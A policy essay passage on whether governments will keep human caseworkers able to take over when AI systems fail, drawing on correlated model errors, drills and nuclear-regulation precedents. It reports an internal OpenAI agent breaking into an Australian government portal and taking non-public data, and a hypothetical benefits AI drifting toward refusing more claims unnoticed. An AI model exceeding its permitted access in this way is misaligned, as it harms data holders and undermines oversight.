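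The people with most to lose from cutting a fallback would be hard to organise. It protects whoever is claiming when the AI fails, perhaps ten years from now, and those people don't yet know who they are. Caseworkers know their jobs are at risk, and their union would probably object, but a minister could easily dismiss this as defending jobs that the AI had made unnecessary. In Canada, the earlier case closest to back-office work, the government removed pay advisers from their departments and the capacity was lost, even though employees used the advisers daily and both groups had unions.

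An agency also wouldn't need an outside regulator's consent to drop its human fallback, because neither the US nor the European rules on government AI require it to keep people who could replace the AI.

A scare, such as a serious failure of government AI, could still create strong support for keeping caseworkers, particularly if payments stopped for weeks. But by then the agency might already have lost them. States were able to return to paper ballots within a few years because they could buy scanners and print the ballots. Replacing caseworkers would probably take longer, and the agency would need to do most of it before the public forgot the failure.

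Some government services are more likely than benefits offices to keep their human fallbacks. Air traffic controllers, election officials and nuclear inspectors already work under outside scrutiny, and their mistakes quickly become public. Tax audits, fraud checks, grant decisions and payroll get much less scrutiny, and mistakes there are much less likely to come to light quickly. It is also easy to compare AI with staff on this work, and governments can save a lot in wages by replacing them, so finance ministries may well look for cuts first in the fallbacks with the least protection.

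## What are the best reasons to think AI will be different?

Governments may treat AI differently from GPS or payroll software. The most persuasive reason is that an agency that loses one AI can often switch to another within days. In an outage or a dispute with a supplier, a second AI would do far more than 100 caseworkers could. It would help much less if both systems made the same mistakes, and not at all if a court stopped automated decisions. An agency can also use AI to train its own standby staff. The other arguments are weaker, because governments may well go on employing plenty of people and worrying about AI without keeping anyone who can do the AI's work.

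### Another AI would be a better backup than people

An official who could afford only one kind of backup would have good reason to choose a second AI over human staff. If the benefits agency's AI stopped, a second AI could decide all 10,000 weekly claims, while the 100 caseworkers could decide only 2,000. The second AI would probably make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, and it would not get out of practice or cost much while idle. US agencies that had to give up Claude in 2026 mostly managed by switching to another company's model.

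The main objection is that whatever stops the first AI may also stop the second. Safety engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of failures that have a common cause, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, applies it to AI. Suppose each of two AIs fails badly one year in 50. If the failures were independent, the agency would lose both once in 2,500 years. If a tenth of the failures had a common cause, that would happen about once in 430 years, and if half did, about once a century.

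The human fallback in the earlier example failed one time in five when called on, so the agency would lose both it and the AI once in 250 years. A second AI would be more reliable than the human fallback only if fewer than about 19 percent of failures had a cause common to both AIs. That share is hard to estimate because such failures are rare. A second AI would also handle the whole workload, which the caseworkers could not.

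Different AI companies can depend on the same buildings and networks. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the partners that use its computers. Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). A fault at one AI company could therefore plausibly take down a competitor's model. Nobody has confirmed that the outages had a common cause, and all three services recovered within hours.

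AIs from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, a second AI will become a less independent backup as both systems improve, although both will also make fewer mistakes.

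Choosing models that differ from one another reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by patterns in the text they produced, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten tests. After an adjustment for chance, the most dissimilar pairs shared wrong answers about half as much as the most similar pairs, but still more than independent models would.

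*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

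Buying from a different company may add little protection against joint failures once the model is different. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of systems built from several AI agents, found that changing the model made joint failures less likely, but found no clear extra benefit from changing the company. It tested only one replacement from the same company and one from another, so it offers little guidance on purchasing.

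*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. Models may all fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. That possibility matters for explaining the errors but matters less to the agency, because if both AIs fail on the same hard claims, switching between them won't help those claimants. Caseworkers' errors aren't fully independent of the AI's either, since caseworkers are also more likely to get hard claims wrong.

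### When are two AIs independent enough?

The answer depends on what has gone wrong.

| What goes wrong | What the two AIs must not share | Value of a second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Cloud service, data centre, network | High |
| Withdrawal by the supplier or its government | Supplier, and preferably home country | High |
| Bad decisions | Mistakes on the same claims | High only if tests show that their mistakes differ |
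| Ban on automated decisions | Nothing would be enough, since the ban covers both | None |

Two AIs having different brand names is weak evidence that they will make bad decisions independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI that writes and checks software, lists six things that two AIs can share, including training data, an ancestor model and the tools around them. Changing the supplier deals with one of the six and part of another. Ghanem instead proposes measuring independence by dividing the rate at which a checking AI misses the first AI's mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the two share blind spots.

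The benefits agency could run this test by mixing its AI's known mistakes with caseworkers' mistakes and asking the second AI to find them. Suppose the first AI gets 300 of a week's 10,000 claims wrong, and the second AI also gets 3 percent wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second AI would repeat about 9 of the 300. If it repeated 150, half of those claimants would still get a wrong decision after the agency switched to the second AI.

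Governments should be able to build a more independent backup. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many equally accurate models for the same task can disagree about individual people, but that ordinary training often fails to produce such variety. A government could pay for a deliberately different model. It could also keep the old rules engine, which follows written rules and so does not pick up errors from training data. Ghanem makes a similar case for conventional checking tools, but only for the kinds of fault they cover.

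This argument would be much stronger if several agencies ran two AIs on the same claims for a few years and found that they seldom made the same mistakes or went down at the same time. That would justify relying on a second AI as the backup for most failures. A government would still need people in case of a legal ruling against all automated decisions, since that would apply to the second AI too.

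### AI makes it cheap to keep people ready

Keeping people in practice used to mean paying them to do the job. An AI could write realistic practice claims, mark a caseworker's answers, explain the mistakes and keep every file in a form people can read. Officials with other jobs could then stay ready part-time, as army reservists do.

The national service in the earlier break-even example spent €20 million a year on 250 standby staff. If 250 officials from elsewhere in government instead practised for ten of their roughly 220 working days a year, their time would cost about €0.9 million. That would be worth paying for even in the row of the table where the AI had become reliable and the fallback prevented only €4 million of losses a year, provided that part-time practice worked as well as having standby staff.

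AI might also free up officials' time. The Straits Times reports that in a ten-month French trial, an AI assistant cut the time officials spent on writing by about 12 percent. At that rate, an official who spends 40 percent of their working time writing would save about ten working days a year.

All this makes a fallback affordable, in the sense that the savings from AI would exceed its cost. But it will be funded only if somebody puts it in the budget and defends it every year. The government could afford both Loran-C and the Naval Academy's star navigation lessons, but gave them up.

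The savings may also be committed elsewhere before anyone asks for a share to fund practice. The Dutch government has already booked its savings. In Britain, *Government may need to rethink its search area* (2026), by two consultants in Civil Service World, predicts that the efficiencies behind the 2025 Spending Review targets will come mainly from AI in back-office work. A department that has promised those savings to the Treasury can't also spend them on practice days. Part-time practice is also easy to lose because a busy manager can postpone the training until next year without abolishing a post.

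It is also uncertain how well simulated practice would work. Airline pilots who had practised with false instrument readings did no better than others when an unfamiliar fault appeared. If the agency built its practice claims from the AI's past decisions, caseworkers would learn the AI's mistakes along with the rules. They would also need to be able to work without the tutor, which might be part of the system that failed.

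An agency could test the training by switching off its AI for a day without warning, then comparing officials who had practised on simulated claims with caseworkers who decide real ones. A named budget line for the training that survived two or three rounds of cuts would be better evidence that governments would pay for it than any estimate of how little it costs.

### Handing work back to people would do harm

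The standby team would keep its skills by deciding real claims. Because it is less accurate than the AI, about 5,200 more people a year would get a wrong decision. Some would lose money they were entitled to, and the agency would have to tell them that a less accurate decision-maker had handled their claim so that staff could practise.

In an emergency, a minister could be right to keep a faulty AI running rather than hand its work back to caseworkers. If the AI's error rate doubled to 6 percent, it would still be more accurate than the caseworkers, and switching it off would leave 8,000 claims a week undecided.

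*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and also found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, but to worsen them where the AI was better. Most of the experiments were not government casework, and the AI in them is now several generations old. But the pattern suggests that human review will lower accuracy in more kinds of work as AI overtakes staff.

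A later result from a real court was more favourable to people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk scores in a randomly chosen subset of bail cases. The scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the scores alone would have given worse results than the judge did. The algorithm was a simple scoring system, so this is weak evidence about current AI. But it does show why a government should test whether AI is better at each kind of work before acting on that claim.

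Another version of the argument is that AI would often provide oversight where there is none now, rather than replace human oversight. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of how American law controls government agencies, Caputo (2026) argues that courts have long checked whether an agency followed the right steps because they couldn't judge whether its decision was right. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." One recent air pollution standard took three years to revise and drew 700,000 comments. Caputo suggests that judges, legislators and the public could use AI to examine the evidence behind such decisions themselves.

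That is a good argument for AI oversight. In the benefits agency, an appeals office sees only the claims that people contest, while an AI could examine all 10,000. But if automated decisions had to stop, the agency would still need people to make them, even with an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer may also be too lenient. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models' answers overstated their accuracy because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

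The agency could avoid most of the harm from practice by having caseworkers decide claims without seeing the AI's answer, while normally sending claimants the AI's decision. It would pay the same wages, but claimants would not get worse decisions, and staff could investigate the roughly one claim in ten where the caseworker and the AI disagreed. However, people may take less care over decisions that don't count.

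In an emergency, caseworkers often shouldn't be compared with a working AI. If the agency is barred from using its AI, the alternative to a caseworker with an 8 percent error rate is no decision. If the AI is running badly, the agency should, on accuracy alone, keep using it until its error rate passes 8 percent, or a higher figure if the caseworkers are out of practice.

A randomised trial on real benefits claims could settle much of this by comparing the AI alone, caseworkers alone and the two together, with an independent panel marking the decisions. The trial should include claims the AI is known to get wrong, since those matter most when the agency decides whether to stop it.

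### Governments rarely shrink

Dutch government headcount rose by 41 percent between 2018 and 2025, and Britain's civil service has grown by more than a third in a decade, according to The Straits Times. If the Dutch government made its planned 15 percent cut in full from the 2025 level, it would still employ about a fifth more people than in 2018. It may not cut that many jobs, because previous cuts were followed by new hiring.

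Governments are also slow to give up old computers. Canada used its previous pay system for about 40 years. In 2019 the US audit office, GAO, listed ten critical federal systems that needed replacing, the oldest of which was about 51 years old. The benefits agency might therefore keep its caseworkers and its rules engine for decades just because nobody got round to removing them.

But governments can shrink quickly when their leaders insist. The Straits Times' comparison of the Dutch plan with the United States implies that about 300,000 federal employees left their jobs in 2025. Caputo points out that the US government is cutting its expert staff just as it adopts AI.

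A more basic problem is that headcount doesn't measure what people can do. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's old systems still used it and too few people understood them.

Rehiring might not restore the lost skills either. An agency that dismissed 400 caseworkers and changed its mind after a year could probably get many of them back. After ten years, most recruits would never have decided a claim without AI. The agency might also be hiring for different skills. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, has called for "a new cadre of workforce" rather than retraining for the civil service. Marieke Blom, the ING economist, expects AI to create work for officials partly by flooding them with complaints. Complaints staff have to read files and apply the rules,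 so they would make better emergency caseworkers than software engineers would. They would still need training and the legal power to grant a claim.

Inertia also favors whatever a government already uses. It helps keep caseworkers in place while they are the ones deciding claims, but once an AI has done the job for ten years and other departments have connected their systems to it, inertia will make the AI hard to remove.

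The Dutch plan will be a useful test. Each year until 2035, researchers could count the officials in each agency who had decided a case without AI in the past twelve months. If that number fell close to zero while total headcount held up, the slow pace of government would have preserved jobs without preserving human fallback capacity.

### AI incidents will keep governments cautious

GPS has been so reliable that ministers have had few reminders of what they would lose without it. AI causes problems more often, and regular incidents might sustain support for human fallback.

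On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

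The Australian government responded to the OpenAI breach by setting up a taskforce and a rapid review. In November it announced that it would create an AI regulator and require companies to report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It also planned "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

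None of these measures would require Services Australia to keep staff who can work without AI. This is understandable, because the breach came from another organisation's AI and did not stop any service, so the obvious remedies were better computer security and faster reporting by AI companies. The incident could even lead to more automation, since an official might sensibly decide to have an AI read the security inbox around the clock. An incident strengthens the case for fallback only if people conclude from it that they need a way to manage without AI, and most incidents won't clearly lead to that conclusion.

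Attention may not last long enough either, because governments would have to fund a fallback through ten or twenty annual budgets. The Medicare breach was still in the news in early December, nearly three months after OpenAI reported it. But neither the interest in levees after Hurricane Katrina nor the German cockpit rule after the Germanwings crash lasted three years. Repeated AI incidents could renew the concern, or people could get used to them, as they have with stolen passwords.

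Australia's 2027 law will be an early sign of how far caution leads to preparation. If it requires important services to show that they can run without their AI, and if budgets in the early 2030s still fund this, incidents will have had a lasting effect on fallback capacity. A law that covers only AI companies would be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would leave the standby team as vulnerable to cuts as before.

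### Could cutting the fallback be right?

Governments would sometimes be right not to keep human fallback capacity. Britain's air traffic control had good reasons not to hire enough people to enter most flight plans by hand. A department that loses a drafting tool can write its own letters. A tax office could probably choose returns for audit at random for a month without doing much harm. Paying people to stand by for such work would take money from services that need it more.

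The benefits agency is a harder case. Its 100 standby caseworkers cost €80,000 each, or €8 million a year. They provide cover during outages and give the agency some ability to refuse an AI system or its supplier. It might want to refuse if the supplier triples its price or won't let auditors examine the model, or if ministers decide that the system treats people unfairly. If the agency had no other way to do the work, it would probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

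A second AI supplier gives a government much of the same freedom as human fallback staff, often at a lower cost. The Dutch government says it will favour domestic and European suppliers, which would also make it less dependent on decisions in Washington or Beijing. Governments would still need people when every available AI has the same fault, or when all the suppliers insist on the same unacceptable condition.

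If the chance of such a situation is 2 percent each year, the standby team pays for itself from this benefit alone when being able to refuse would be worth at least €400 million, or about €770 for every claim the agency decides in a year. So high a value is implausible in a price dispute, since the AI saves only about €32 million a year in wages. It is more plausible if the AI has been wrongly turning down large numbers of people and would otherwise continue for months. Even then, the team could take over only a fifth of the work.

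The ability to refuse can be useful even if a government never uses it, because a supplier that might lose the contract has a reason to offer better terms. On these invented figures, though, that ability probably justifies only part of the team's cost. Cutting the team to 50 and spending some of the savings on a second supplier might be a sound decision.

### What reliability scores miss

The case for cutting fallback staff relies heavily on evidence that the AI decides well. Reliability scores usually compare the AI's decisions with answers already marked as correct. This works for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a claimant's income is below the limit, but works badly for questions that depend on judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job.

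Suppose 1,500 of the agency's 10,000 weekly claims are of this kind. The AI used to accept 70 percent of them, and after several updates it accepts 50 percent. It gives a sensible explanation each time, and no single refusal is clearly wrong. The AI still scores 97 percent on the agency's accuracy tests, because those tests use claims with known answers. As a result, 300 more people a week go without benefits, though no minister or parliament decided on this change.

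Public bodies had this problem long before AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) points out that agencies usually know more about their work than the legislatures that created them, and can drift from the purpose they were given. Legislatures and courts deal with this partly by making agencies give reasons and consult the public. Caputo thinks similar requirements could help with AI, and that researchers may eventually learn more about why an AI made a decision than anyone can about why a person did. That would weaken the case for human fallback. But well-written reasons would not have revealed the change in the example, because each refusal was defensible by itself.

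*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European AI Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit AI agents poorly. It describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude found out which drinks employees wanted and stocked them, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked, and the shop lost money. Anyone scoring only its choice of drinks would have thought it was doing well. Later models did better in the same office. The shop's problem was visible in its profit figure, but a benefits agency has no such figure to show whether it is carrying out what parliament wanted.

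The agency could see from its own records that the AI was accepting fewer people. To find out whether the claims had changed or the AI had drifted, it would need someone else to judge the same claims, and a second AI might have drifted in the same direction. Ghanem similarly argues that checking against a written specification can't reveal errors in the specification itself, and concludes that people must keep authority over it.

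Caseworkers have their own habits and are also unelected, so their disagreement with the AI gives ministers a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. Caseworkers are only useful as a check if they decide before they see the AI's answer, because afterwards their judgement is no longer independent.

Detecting this kind of drift takes far fewer people than replacing the AI. Ten caseworkers could judge 200 claims of the disputed kind in a week. If they still applied the old standard, they would accept about 140 where the AI accepted 100, a gap too large to be due to chance. But ten people could decide only 2 percent of the agency's claims. If ministers then wanted to stop the AI but had no other system they trusted, they would have to leave it running even though they knew what was wrong.

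## What would make human fallback politically durable?

A human fallback would be hardest to cut if an agency had to keep it to continue using its AI. Cutting the standby team would then immediately stop the agency from using the AI, instead of only harming claimants years later. US nuclear regulation works roughly this way, and it helped keep a finished $6 billion power station from opening. Having people decide a small random share of cases every day is probably the cheapest way to preserve their skills, but on its own this practice would be easy to cut because few people outside the agency would notice. No safeguard can guarantee funding for the fallback, because a later legislature can repeal it, and officials can weaken most safeguards without a repeal.

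### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six US reforms after Congress passed them, and most of them eroded. They are a useful comparison for human fallback because they were meant to benefit the general public and had no powerful group behind them.

The 1986 tax reform removed special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which reversed parts of the reform, according to Kamarck in *Reinventing Reform*. Congress reformed farm subsidies in 1996, but large subsidies were back by 2002, after crop prices fell. Neither reform had changed politicians' incentives to do favours for particular groups.

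Airline deregulation lasted. It abolished the agency that had defended the old system and bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation (Kelman 2008, *How to sustain reforms*). New airlines appeared, and companies invested in new routes. Anyone who wanted to restore the old rules would have had few allies and many opponents. Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they create groups that would lose from repeal and change the organisations that make policy.

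Human fallback does badly on both counts. Nobody knows which claimants will need it, and the finance ministry has the same reasons to cut it after a fallback law passes as before. Support from staff would help but might not be enough. Patashnik gave a mixed verdict on the procurement reforms of the 1990s, which were popular with career officials, because Congress still had an incentive to look for scandals. (Kelman helped lead those reforms and agreed with him.)

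Substantial change may be a greater danger to human fallback than outright repeal. On a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Patashnik described research by Berry, Burden and Howell on how long federal programmes survive. In each year of its first decade, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1 percent chance of ending. At those rates, 34 to 40 percent of programmes would change substantially or end within ten years, including about 10 percent that would end.

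Patashnik describes the "smothering" of reforms, which stay in law while later policies destroy their spirit. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer add that opponents can deprive a programme of resources, and that reformers can rarely guarantee what happens later. A fallback law could therefore remain in force for 20 years while the standby team disappeared.

### Giving people a random share of the cases

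Suppose an agency larger than the benefits agency handles 1,000,000 cases a year, and one officer can decide 600. If a law requires officers to decide a random 3 percent of cases, that is 30,000 cases a year, enough work for 50 officers. Deciding every case without AI would take about 1,667 officers. At €80,000 each, the 50 officers cost €4 million a year, or €4 for every case the agency handles.

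The agency has to choose the cases at random because a manager would be tempted to send the officers easy ones. A random sample also lets the agency compare people and the AI fairly. But it gives the officers little practice with rare problems. If 1,000 of the million cases involved a foreign pension, the officers would see about 30 of them a year, fewer than one each. The agency would do better to add extra cases of the difficult kinds.

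If the agency lost its AI, the 50 officers would train new staff. We assume that each trained officer can train four more people in six months while still deciding cases, and that trainees decide no cases until they finish.

| Time without the AI | Trained officers | Share of new cases they can decide | Undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 3% | 0 |
| 6 months | 250 | 15% | 485,000 |
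| 12 months | 1,250 | 75% | 910,000 |
| 18 months | 1,667 | 100% | 1,035,000 |

The third round would need to train only 417 people. By then the agency could keep up with new cases, but it would have a backlog of more than a year's work. The design therefore lets the agency rebuild its staff but provides almost no immediate coverage.

The timetable is also optimistic, since the agency would have to recruit 200 people at once and then 1,000 more. If each officer could train only two people in six months, there would be 1,350 officers after 18 months, enough for 81 percent of new cases. Former officers who came back would need less training. In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. But they argue that relearning still takes time, which someone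 who has to take over from an AI doesn't have.

In the first month the officers could decide 2,500 of about 83,000 cases. If one case in ten were urgent, they could decide fewer than a third of the urgent cases, even if they worked on nothing else. The agency would have to rank urgent cases in advance, perhaps starting with people who have no income or are terminally ill, and mark the files so that staff could find them without the AI. It would also need an emergency rule for everyone else, such as continuing payments at their last amount.

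The US food stamp programme is a partial precedent. States must re-examine a random sample of cases, and the federal government can make a state pay if its error rate is too high. The reviewers check earlier decisions, but they have to work through the whole case to do it. The reviews have lasted for decades, probably because money depends on the results.

Auditors would defend the random share of cases decided by officers if they used it to measure the AI's errors, and so would the officers. But a manager could easily undermine it by letting officers see the AI's answer first. Officers could then end up approving the AI's answer in all 30,000 cases they decide each year, while the published share stayed at 3 percent.

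A minister could even present abolition as an improvement, since at the error rates used earlier, 1,500 fewer people a year would get a wrong decision. If the agency instead let the AI's decision take effect in the sampled cases, the officers' work would look like an expensive exercise.

Trimming the team would also seem harmless. If the agency started with 25 officers instead of 50, rebuilding would take only about two and a half months longer, and with 10 officers, six months longer. With none, the agency would have no one of its own to train new officers.

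### Making a tested fallback a condition of using AI

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules on emergency planning. Under the 1980 rule, as the NRC announced it, a plant needed emergency plans from its operator and from state and local governments to get a licence or continue operating.

The current version, *Emergency plans* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), bars the NRC from issuing a first operating licence unless it finds reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency. The operator must keep enough staff on site at all times to begin the response, train responders, hold regular drills and correct the problems the drills reveal.

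The Shoreham plant on Long Island showed how strong such a condition can be. In 1983 the county legislature resolved that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the governor ordered state officials not to approve the company's evacuation plan. The company finished the plant in 1984 and got permission for low-power tests, but agreed in 1989 never to operate it. Local electricity customers paid most of the plant's $6 billion cost.

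A fallback rule for AI would require an independent body to watch an agency's staff run the essential part of a function without AI before the AI could take over. That body would defend the fallback because its job would be to check it. The agency's managers and its AI supplier would also have a reason to keep the fallback, because the agency could lose the AI if it cut the fallback. But they might find it easier to lobby against the rule.

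The threat to withhold approval works best before the agency has dismissed its caseworkers. The Shoreham nuclear plant had never supplied customers commercially, so keeping it closed left nobody without electricity. If the benefits agency failed its test after ten years with AI, switching the AI off would stop payments to the people the rule is meant to protect. The regulator would almost certainly grant an exemption, much as US agencies can waive their current AI rules.

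A useful condition therefore needs a milder penalty. The nuclear rules have one for new plants that hold a combined construction and operating licence. If an exercise reveals problems in off-site emergency preparations, the plant may run at no more than 5 percent power until they are fixed, according to the eCFR. Without interrupting payments, an AI regulator could bar the agency from giving the AI any new work, or make the finance ministry return enough of the booked saving to rebuild the team.

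The nuclear rule also has several provisions that weaken it. The NRC doesn't have to repeat its finding when it renews a licence, although it continues to inspect the plant. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, bases its part of the finding mainly on a review of the plans. An applicant that falls short can argue that there are "other compelling reasons" to let the plant run. If local governments refuse to take part, as they did at Shoreham, the NRC may now presume that they would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency.

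The NRC proposed loosening more of its detailed emergency planning rules in July 2026. The proposal includes "more flexible, risk-informed emergency planning zones" and would allow performance-based emergency planning for every type of reactor (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission would keep the central finding but allow more flexibility in public warning systems, changes to emergency plans and exercises held before a plant opens.

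Some of this may be sensible, since a small reactor may endanger fewer people than a large one. But an AI rule could be weakened in the same way if a government kept the requirement for a "tested fallback" and gradually accepted easier tests.

### A levy on AI contracts

A levy would give the fallback its own income, so the standby team would not have to compete for money every year. FEMA already charges nuclear operators for some of its work on the emergency plans their plants make necessary, including developing scenarios for exercises, according to the eCFR.

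There is some evidence that dedicated income helps programmes last. Stuart Kasdin, who studied how long US programmes last, told the Niskanen Center that programmes with annual funding had the shortest lives and those with a dedicated source of income tended to last longer. His examples were Social Security and Medicare, which also have tens of millions of beneficiaries who vote. A small fund for standby caseworkers would not have that many voters behind it, even with dedicated income.

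The contract price would be a poor basis for the levy, since 10 percent of Anthropic's $1 a year is ten cents. A charge per case would be harder to avoid. In the agency with a million cases, €4 a case would pay for all 50 officers. Suppliers would probably add any levy to their prices, so the agency would pay most of it.

The fund's managers and the officers who depended on it would defend it, but suppliers and agencies would gain from abolishing it. A finance ministry could also keep the levy and spend the money elsewhere, as several US states have done with the fees they collect on phone bills for 911 emergency calls. Diverting the money would be harder to justify if the levy paid an outside body to run the drills, so a levy might be a better way to pay the testers than the standby team.

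### A legal minimum with published drills

A law could require a benefits agency to be able to decide 20 percent of a normal week's claims in a week without AI. An independent auditor would choose the week, have the AI switched off without warning, and publish how many claims the staff decided and how many they got right. The test would reveal problems that a headcount misses, such as files that staff can't open or caseworkers whose authority to sign awards has lapsed.

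The closest precedent is again nuclear power. The NRC's *About Emergency Preparedness* explains that the commission evaluates a full-scale exercise at each plant at least once every two years and, between exercises, tracks performance indicators against set thresholds.

Auditors, opposition politicians and journalists could all use the results of a published annual drill, and voters can understand a story like "agency fails emergency test". If voters value prevention but seldom hear about it, as Gilens and colleagues suggest, the drill would bring it to their attention every year.

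A government could weaken the requirement by testing less often. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company asked the NRC to require exercises at each site every two years instead of every year, arguing that the annual exercise was only one of many signs that a plant was ready. The company may have been right, and two years is now the standard interval for full-scale exercises. But an agency could use the same argument to hold drills every five years, and then every ten.

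Agencies could also ask for advance notice, or rehearse the same easy scenario each time. To prevent this, the auditor would need to choose the date and scenario and have a budget that the agency doesn't control. The legal minimum could also become a maximum. If the law required 20 percent coverage, the finance ministry would have a good excuse to cut anything above that, even in a service where 40 percent was worth paying for.

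### An enforceable right to a human decision

EU data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Claimants and their lawyers can defend such a right without waiting for a regulator. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person sign off at the end does not always satisfy the law.

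US federal rules offer nothing comparable. By its own terms, Vought's 2025 memo on federal AI "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant can't use it to sue an agency that has no caseworkers left.

The right would preserve only as much capacity as people asked for. If 1 percent of the benefits agency's claimants wanted a human decision, the agency would need five caseworkers. Fewer people would probably ask as the AI became faster and more accurate. An agency could also discourage requests by letting the wait for a human decision grow to six months while the AI answered within a day.

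Legislatures can also narrow the right directly. The EU law lets national governments authorise automated decisions if they provide suitable safeguards, and Britain loosened its own version in 2025. The right is probably worth having for fairness, but it would preserve fallback better if the law also set a maximum waiting time and required the person deciding to work from the original file.

### Letting the authority to use AI expire

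A legislature could allow an agency to use AI for a function for five years at a time. The agency would have to stop using it unless the legislature voted to renew the authority. Critics of the AI would have a regular chance to raise their concerns, and legislators who wanted more say over the agency would have a reason to defend the arrangement.

Nuclear plants also run on licences that expire. The first lasts up to 40 years and each renewal up to 20, but the July 2026 proposal would allow renewals of up to 40 years. Permits that approve a site before construction now last at most 20 years, and the proposal would remove their fixed expiry date. The NRC gives practical reasons, including its experience that operators deal with ageing equipment in time. If an AI had worked well for two or three terms, its agency would have similar reasons to ask for longer ones.

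Patashnik's advice on expiry dates suggests that renewal would become routine. He told the Niskanen Center that if Congress has to make some programmes temporary, it should choose those most likely to build a strong constituency, because legislators will be under pressure to renew them. AI that decides claims within a day would have such a constituency, including claimants, the supplier and the finance ministry. If the service had run for ten years without caseworkers, voting against renewal would also mean stopping it.

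Governments should therefore set an expiry date for the AI's authority, but not for the fallback requirement. They could easily do the reverse. The NRC has proposed a "sunset rule" that would trim largely unused provisions and set up constant re-examination of future rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. The proposed changes are small, but a fallback requirement is largely unused whenever the AI works, so a review of this kind could easily recommend dropping it.

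### Do governments bind themselves as tightly as banks?

The EU already requires financial firms to prepare for losing their technology suppliers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022), which has applied since January 2025, firms must be able to leave a technology contract without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the service to clients. They must have documented exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move their data.

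A more detailed European Union standard (2024) requires firms to test their continuity plans against "severe but plausible scenarios" and to include services that outside suppliers provide.

DORA doesn't require a bank to keep people who can work without AI. A bank could satisfy the rules on exit by using a second supplier, and might then have no way to cope with a flaw that both suppliers' models share. DORA still requires much more of a bank than US rules require of a federal agency. Vought's memo requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI if the AI falls short. Its only provision on dependence is that agencies "should consider" contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in.

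European governments haven't applied DORA to their own ministries either. Their central government bodies do fall under a more general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, which requires business continuity measures. But NIS2 lets each country decide whether to fine its own public bodies for breaking the rules.

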